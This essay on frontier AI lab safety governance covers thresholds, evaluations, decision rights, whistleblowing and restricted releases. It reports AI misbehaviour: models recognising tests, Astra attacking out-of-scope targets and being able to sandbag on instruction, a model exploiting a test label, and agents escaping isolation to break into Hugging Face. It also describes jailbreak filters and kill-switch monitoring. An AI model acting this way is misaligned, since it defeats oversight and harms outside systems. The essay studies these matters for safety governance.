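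A lab therefore has to decide whether to apply safeguards when it can neither show nor rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. Applying unneeded safeguards and releasing a dangerous model without them have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, C the cost of applying safeguards, and L the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. Applying safeguards is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L. If safeguards cost $100 million and the expected loss is $5 billion, the lab should apply them once p passes 2% rather than wait until it is 95% sure that the model has the ability.

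Another reason to act early is that safeguards take weeks or months to build. In its framework, OpenAI promises to start work on them when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It also applies the extra requirements for Critical models to models it forecasts will reach that level.

The choice of standard also affects a lab's incentive to test thoroughly. If safeguards apply only when testers have demonstrated an ability, a lab can save money by testing weakly. Requiring safeguards unless testers can rule the ability out reverses that incentive, because a lab that has barely looked cannot rule anything out. Anthropic moved to the second standard in October 2024, when it began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. In May 2025 it applied stronger protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 without having established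 that the model needed them.

The standard also has a drawback. A lab that can never rule out an ability applies the safeguards to every model, and its tests no longer show when something has changed. OpenAI was close to this position in cybersecurity by the end of 2025. In *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg item, Coulton (2025) reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and a dispute followed over whether the company had met its framework's requirements.

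### Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened (specially protected) real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity and without human intervention. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish.

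On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of results and the views of experts. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model. Nearly all the work on safeguards therefore took place while the company's official position was still "cannot rule out".

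The evidence came from automated tests and expert assessments. One automated test, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers give the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, then record how far the model gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

ExploitBench uses known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown ones, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen relevant material in training. In one task, Astra could not use the flaw that testers had given it, but it recalled a different known flaw and used that to complete the task.

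OpenAI responded by building a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used far less computation. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which was not part of the test but bears more directly on the threshold than the scores do. The results come from a version with special access for security work, which most customers don't get.

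The expert assessments came closest to testing the threshold itself. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to work on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. They could supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It compromised the browser after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The operating system also took up to 12 hours.

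An outside company, Irregular, ran its own tests, which included 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the successes used unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether all this meets the first condition depends on how one reads "many", "hardened" and "without human intervention". OpenAI described two expert targets in detail, which is not clearly "many" systems. OpenAI called its browser and operating system "hardened", but Irregular's finding suggests that the firm reserves "fully hardened" for something tougher. The specialists asked Astra to adapt its attack, which was arguably a small human intervention. When OpenAI announced the finding, it said the ability worked "without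 a person guiding each step", which is an easier standard to meet than "without human intervention".

A strict reader could have concluded that Astra was just short of Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which meant more work before release. That choice seems right to me, because the browser and operating system results are hard to dismiss and the tests give only a lower bound on Astra's capabilities.

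The wording still left the decision to judgement. For biology, OpenAI published the scores it would treat as warnings, but it gave none in the text of its cybersecurity section.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it judged Astra by the old version.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Testers can point Astra at a browser and see what happens, but Anthropic's automated-research threshold concerns the speed of a whole field, which no single test can measure. The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into one level for automating entry-level research and another for a dramatic acceleration. Under the version in force since July 2026, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways.

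Under the first test, replacement, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could replace them for $5 billion would count, even if Anthropic dismissed no one. Models that did 95% of the research and left the hardest 5% to people would not meet this test, however much they sped up the rest.

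The second is acceleration, which Anthropic defines as double the normal rate of progress. Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold gain becomes an 81-fold one. An 18-fold gain would be only about 32% faster than normal, because 9 to the power of 1.32 is roughly 18.

The rate of progress has to be double what Anthropic would have expected, and also double the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that the trend would lead to still faster progress. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling that input does not necessarily double progress.

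OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is far more demanding on speed. A model meets it either by sustaining, for several months, a pace that delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or by being a superhuman AI research scientist. OpenAI calls the speed measure a "lagging indicator", because months of very fast progress would have to pass before anyone could confirm it. Anthropic avoids that delay by also counting progress that it expects, but its finding then rests on a forecast. Careful forecasters can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over the company's July models.

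Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes to match what it had meant. The July revision addressed a hypothetical case in which a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even though AI was responsible for half of the progress, because a trend held level by two opposing forces might well stay level.

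That reasoning holds only while the shortage lasts. Once the chips arrived, progress could jump to double speed, and the lab would immediately need its strongest safeguards. A threshold based on what the models contribute would have given earlier warning, but it requires estimating how fast research would have gone without them, which nobody can observe. Anthropic says it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements.

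### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took the opposite approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 and set limits that anyone could read off a scoreboard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarised them in a comparison of company frameworks. For biological and chemical risk, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. xAI also planned to add limits based on other benchmarks.

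Staff cannot argue about the meaning of a precise limit like "1 in 20" just before a launch, and an outsider with access to the questions could check the result. But a limit is only useful if it reflects the danger, and the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had tied neither limit to a threat scenario or to a particular safeguard.

The biology limit measures how often a model refuses, which is a property of its safeguards, and not how much the model knows. A weak model that answered 1 in 10 questions, all of them badly, would fail, while a model that gave expert answers to 1 in 25 would pass. A low answer rate also may not stop a persistent user. If each rewording of a refused question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher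 or lower.

The result also depends on how hard the questions are to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, where attackers try to get round a model's refusals. It would have failed a 1-in-20 limit on that set, but would probably pass easily on plainly worded questions. The MASK limit is harder to defend, because a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would satisfy it. It is hard to think of a loss-of-control scenario in which that rate would be reassuring.

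### Fixed tests and fixed schedules

Anthropic's approach was initially closer to xAI's. Its first policy relied on tests the company specified in advance and a full round of evaluation at least every three months. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 and gave its reasons in its change log.

Anthropic decided that predefined tests could miss new risks or be much more cautious than the real threshold required. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic found that the three-month cycle "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough testing and better methods, so it moved to six months but kept the rule about fourfold growth in effective compute. The short cycle had produced what Bromley and Powell call means-ends decoupling, since teams could meet every deadline and still learn little about the danger.

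Other labs' experience supports part of this explanation, because tests quickly stop being informative. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests before Astra because its models had become too good at them, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests for novices. It also dropped a protein-binding test after some interim versions of a model used a label left in the test software to work out a fact that testers had withheld. If a board had approved those tests a year earlier, it would have committed the company to relying on poor evidence.

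Fixing tests in advance stops a lab from choosing its evidence after seeing the results. If a lab can replace any test, it can replace one it has just failed. Outsiders can tell whether this has happened only if the lab publishes results from both the old and new tests, as OpenAI did for the biology tests it was retiring.

OpenAI has handled time pressure differently, by automating much of its testing so that evaluations could keep pace with more frequent releases and reserving slower studies for cases that need them. Since the summer it has also tied testing more closely to a model's progress. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. This is probably better for a decision to pause or proceed than testing on a fixed schedule, because the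 result arrives when someone has to decide. It offers less protection during a long training run, when a model can gain abilities for weeks without reaching the next review.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. That assumption has weakened as models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a nearly final version of Astra over three days. In 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting the figure was 51%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

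Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes gave correct reasons. The results overstate the danger if Astra attacked only when it had recognised the simulation, but the institute does not yet know whether it did.

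One partial remedy is to exclude runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a test, though this misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer, so awareness of being tested does not seem to explain the improvement.

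For capability thresholds, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sandbag undetected when testers told it to. There is no evidence that it did so unprompted during the capability tests. If it had, the Critical finding in cybersecurity would still stand, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. But OpenAI's ratings of below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement could be wrong, because both rely on scores that fell below a threshold.

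## Who has the authority to stop or approve

A test result changes a lab's plans only if someone with enough authority acts on it. A decision right is the recognised authority to make or veto a given decision. An adviser without one can recommend a pause, but the work carries on if the person in charge disagrees. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of who does what when a model may be dangerous. At Anthropic, a central figure is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's framework.

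| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the assessment | Staff compile a Capabilities Report and, for models past a threshold, a Safeguards Report | The company's subject experts write the Risk Report |
| Criticises it | Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can ask for more tests or outside opinions | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Recommends | SAG | No separate body |
| Decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and RSO together |
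| Learns of the decision | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Can overrule | Board | Board and trust each have a veto if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise the board has only its general powers over the company |

### OpenAI's advisory group

The SAG reviews test results and judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which probably leads it to favor fixes over a complete halt.

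The chief executive or a designated deputy makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the SAG, so the group cannot hold up a launch by leaving its review unfinished. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. A member who often recommended delay would depend on the same executives for reappointment.

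OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can still influence decisions without a veto. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations, so they could find out if the chief executive had overruled it. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a release but not the group's advice.

Only the board can overrule the chief executive, either by reversing a decision or by ordering a different one. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The framework does not require the board's approval in advance. This matters more for releases than for training, because reversing a decision to continue training mostly means losing some computing time, while reversing a release cannot undo what people have already done with the model.

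OpenAI's framework seems to leave the company's leadership no choice when a model reaches a Critical threshold. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But leadership makes "all final decisions" under the same framework, which does not specify whether that includes letting work continue during a halt.

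### Anthropic's two approvals

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO both review the Risk Report and other staff's criticism of it, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to any development or deployment plans that depend on it. This seems to mean that either of them can block a plan by refusing to approve it, which would give the RSO a veto that no member of OpenAI's SAG has. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can appoint or dismiss the RSO. The veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could dismiss the RSO at will.

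The RSO's job is unusually broad. They propose changes to the policy, interpret it, approve relevant development and deployment decisions, check major contracts against it, ensure the work has enough resources, and receive reports of violations. Combining these duties gives a senior person both the knowledge and the authority to act, but that person may also receive complaints that a plan they approved violates the policy.

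New models can go into use between Risk Reports, so a model doesn't have to wait for one. The next report must then explain how the company decided to deploy the riskier internal models and whether those decisions still look reasonable. For a team with a launch date, the RSO's approval of individual decisions therefore matters more than the joint approval of the report.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report in which the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role", so either can block it. But Anthropic does not specify who judges whether a report meets that condition. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see the report first, so they probably decide whether the rule that limits their own authority applies. The board and the trust could object when they receive the report, but the two executives would already have approved it.

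Anthropic gave the trust more power in April 2026. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. The trust has less power over the policy itself. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Under this wording, the board could amend the policy to remove the trust's veto over marginal-risk decisions, even if the trust objected.

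### Google DeepMind, G42 and the SaferAI scores

Google DeepMind has published much less about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the company's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the document. The framework does not name these bodies or make clear whether they advise or decide. Google may have a detailed internal procedure, but the framework does not show who has the authority to stop a Gemini release.

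G42's framework creates a Frontier AI Governance Board consisting of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs model development. This board and the company's Executive Leadership Committee receive capability test results at least every six months, and G42 also promises annual external audits. At Naver, the company's board or its risk committee makes the final decision, while OpenAI's board can only step in to change a decision.

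Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies received 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest at 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%.

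Governance, which covers decision-making, challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency, had a median score of 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Google DeepMind scored 11%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 75%, which is the "peer ceiling".

The gap between the median and the ceiling was 55 points for governance, the largest of the study's four areas. For risk analysis, the ceiling was only 28%, so no company had a good method for others to copy. In governance, a company could adopt Anthropic's officer, OpenAI's committee and G42's external audits without solving any scientific problem. It is harder to tell from separate scores whether one company could combine all three without confusion over who decides.

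The scores measure what companies wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that a company with strong internal practice and a short document would score badly. The scores also reflect whether a process exists more than how good it is. OpenAI received 90% for its advisory committee even though its leadership can bypass the committee. The researchers counted that weakness under a separate criterion, on the ability to challenge management. G42's results deserve a little more caution because SaferAI helped to write its framework, as the researchers disclose. The researchers also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the 2026 changes to the trust's role.

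### What an engineer can stop alone

The frameworks mostly describe decisions made at the top of a company. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined, NVIDIA's comes closest to giving authority to people lower in the company. It describes teams "tasked with risk management" that have the authority to intervene, but it does not specify their exact roles. Under Amazon's framework, evaluators instead report a model that exceeds a critical threshold directly to the senior vice-president for model development, the Chief Security Officer and the company's lawyers.

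In November 2026, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that authorises research jobs across the company. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a job using AI agents must first be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. The job then receives an identification number, which Control Room checks whenever the job requests output from a model. If a stop order arrives, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request.

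CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or an automatic monitor can order a job to stop. This is the clearest public evidence that someone below the leadership can stop work at a frontier lab. But the published accounts leave open whether a researcher can stop a colleague's job, who approves the safety cases, and who can restart a job after a stop. OpenAI has not disclosed how often anyone has used the system to terminate a job.

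Control Room partly changes what happens when nobody acts. An agentic job should never start without an approved safety case, but once approved, it continues until a person or a monitor intervenes.

Labs have a reason to be careful about who can stop a shared run. If 100 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of stopping it by mistake in a given month, the chance of at least one mistaken stop that month is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). This is tolerable if they can restart the run within an hour, but very expensive if each restart needs a week of approvals. A lab that wants researchers to use their right to stop a run should therefore let them quickly reverse a mistaken stop, or managers will discourage them from using that right.

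Team leaders can also slow work without any formal right to stop it, because they assign people and computing time, as the middle managers in Bower's study did. Because that power is informal, a senior manager can override it without recording a decision. Withdrawing a safety case or refusing to approve a report leaves more of a record.

### Reporting a violation

Employees who cannot stop a decision may still be able to report that it breaks the rules. Anthropic's staff can report possible violations of its policy anonymously or under their own names. The recipients they can choose from include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated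 ones.

There is no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive, who gives the other approval. The board should still learn of such a complaint through the quarterly updates, but it may not hear the details until weeks later. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, in a way that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The promise does not permit them to publish confidential material.

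Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can raise concerns about violations through a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI 25% on this, compared with 90% for Anthropic, because the framework itself includes no commitment to protect employees from retaliation. They did not score the separate policy. Microsoft and xAI each received 75%. xAI's protections also cover staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

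A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much such promises leave out. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes as policy violations involving sensitive information. The three then wrote to the board's safety committee, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within the mandates of their jobs when they worked with outsiders. Wang also describes accidentally opening an executive's sensitive email and reporting it within minutes.

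Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules on such contacts during the investigation, and Balesni kept his managers informed about his own work with other companies. The letter is one side's account and does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a safety concern.

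The three also say former colleagues are afraid to speak or to work with outsiders as they used to. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which seems reasonable whatever the facts of the dismissals. A promise to protect people who report violations does not help an employee who can't tell which conversations the company now forbids. If Balogun and Johnson's findings apply, staff will learn the limits more from what happened to these three than from any written policy.

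### OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

The dismissals came after several months of change in OpenAI's safety organisation. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness, leading the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the company.

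In July OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing a staff memo seen by Wired, that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

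The Financial Times then reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. In an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Scandinaro stayed at the company to focus on AI systems that improve themselves.

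The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest, since both describe senior staff who each handle one kind of risk. The Financial Times placed these staff within existing teams. The accounts differ on whether the result is still a Preparedness team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now has an overview of all the risks, but if OpenAI's description is right, Jain does. A leader with three separate groups may still find it harder to notice a risk that spans their subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to interfere with its own training.

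The July change probably matters more for decisions to stop than the dispute over the team's name does. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG and the leader of the safety organisation oversee the process together. That leader now reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI changed the SAG's own powers.

The process still led OpenAI to pause some of its work on Astra about a week after the reported breakup. This is only one case, and evidence as strong as Astra's would have been hard to ignore under any structure. A model with mixed results and a launch date a few days away would be a better test.

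David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in the autumn. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports his view that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint was more about pace and culture than reporting lines, so changing who reports to whom might not have resolved it.

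### Safety staff inside research teams, or apart from them

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Ali and colleagues' interviews with responsible-AI staff support early involvement. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can also notice problems that never reach a formal report.

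A separate safety team can push back against people whose job is to make a model more capable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* sets out both sides of the argument for separation and raises the question of who can object when the safest decision conflicts with releasing a product. If safety staff and model developers share a manager, that manager settles their disagreements and is probably also responsible for the launch date. Safety staff may then drop weak but worrying evidence before anyone outside the team hears of it.

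A lab could put the people who design tests and safeguards inside the research teams, and leave approval to people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. The approvers would rely on the embedded staff for information, so the lab would also need to let those staff report to the approvers directly, without their managers' permission. This seems better to me than putting both groups inside the research teams or both outside them. OpenAI's structure has some of these elements, but leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who cannot block a release, and only the board is outside that chain of authority.

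### Internal audit

Many large organisations also have an internal audit function, which examines whether the organisation's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. It does not approve or block individual products. Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is standard in listed companies and financial firms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how an AI lab could set one up. In the SaferAI study, seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

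Auditors could examine the model itself (for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid), the systems around it (such as access controls and usage monitoring), or governance (including who has the authority to decide and how concerns reach senior people). Gomez and colleagues judge that model audits give the most direct evidence about danger but cost the most, disrupt releases, and go out of date fastest as attackers find new techniques. Governance audits are cheap by comparison and need little specialist equipment.

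Such an audit could count how often OpenAI's chief executive had overruled the SAG or decided without it, or check whether Anthropic's RSO had approved each relevant deployment before it began. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a bad decision would pass if both approvals were in place.

Auditors need access to logs, code and staff, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, with an internal chief audit executive who controls access and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. An internal team may struggle to remain independent in a fast-moving company that its founders still run, and outside assessors can help with that. Four groups began embedded assessments at OpenAI in November 2026, but they examine agreed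 topics and do not replace an audit function that answers to the board.

How often to audit is another difficulty. Major models appeared about every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote, so a company audited once a year would release roughly three between audits. They suggest auditing different layers at different intervals, and they expect governance findings to last longest because governance structures change infrequently. That was less true in 2026. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July, and an audit of OpenAI completed in June would have described reporting lines that the company replaced in July.

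## Releasing a model late or under restrictions

As far as the public record shows, most safety reviews at the leading labs end in a release with conditions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It released them with safeguards fitted to each model's abilities, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### The options short of a stop

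A lab can delay a release, limit who gets the model, filter requests and answers, send risky requests to a weaker model, or offer a reduced version. Labs often combine several of these.

Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the other options work only while the developer controls the model. In July 2025, Sam Altman indefinitely postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety checks. He warned that the company could not take the model back once it was out, Rambler reported. OpenAI released it in August.

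Limits on who can use a model can last days or months. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, as Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). A few days mainly let a company watch for early problems, while months can give software makers time to fix flaws the model finds.

Filters are usually separate models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, but they also block some harmless ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 in every million requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. For every million requests, it would stop 9 or 10 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Labs therefore often exempt customers they have vetted.

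Rerouting makes these mistakes less serious. If the filter flags a biologist's harmless question, the biologist gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this kind of safeguard in June 2026. Rerouting adds no protection against well-disguised dangerous requests, because the filter still has to detect them.

A reduced version can be a smaller model, or the same model with some abilities blocked. The company may still use the full version internally.

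### ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which no earlier model had needed. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to have to refine them.

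Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic launched the model while still testing it. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out the same day, had improved less and kept the baseline protections.

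The main new safeguard was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the filters on them. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would need help with many steps over a long period, so blocking single facts would achieve little. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and exempted some vetted organisations from parts of the filtering.

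Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second (both invented figures), a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

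These measures take staff time and extra computing for requests that pass through the filters, and they wrongly block some questions. Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" and expected the mistaken blocks to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but it gave no figures for either. It did not report a delay to the launch.

Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, so by launch day its "affirmative case" rule prevented it from releasing the model with baseline protections. Yet Anthropic called the decision to use stricter protections proactive, and cited a provision that lets it use a higher standard than it is sure it needs. The decision can reasonably be described as either required or proactive, because the company chose to prepare before it had the Opus 4 results but the rule applied by the time of release.

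The framework probably made a difference here. The filters used computing power and annoyed some customers, and few buyers would have asked for them. Anthropic also applied the new standard to Opus 4 and not to Sonnet 4, which is what we would expect if it were following its tests and not just advertising caution. Internal records could settle the question, especially if they showed an executive proposing to launch Opus 4 with baseline protections and someone citing the policy to refuse.

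However, on 14 May, just before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came from large numbers of people using one without safeguards. That is a fair argument about novices, but Anthropic still made the standard easier shortly before meeting it.

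### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was more restrictive, though no threshold in its framework called for it. Anthropic described a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many tests. The increase in hacking ability was especially large. Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of test attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6, according to *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's technical report. In 72.4% of attempts, the model gained full ability to run code of its choice. Outside testers found that it was the first model to complete one private simulated network attack from start to finish.

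Anthropic restricted the model because of its cybersecurity abilities, not because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as hugobowne notes. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cybersecurity, so Anthropic's executives went further than the policy required.

Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in the participants' own software. It disclosed in a separate risk report that its own staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic tasks. The restriction made it harder for outside attackers to use the model, but it did not address the risk that the model might tamper with Anthropic's own systems or safety research.

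In June, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners. Within about two months, the company was selling the public a stronger model than the one it had withheld. The difference was in the safeguards, which Anthropic itself described as imperfect, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

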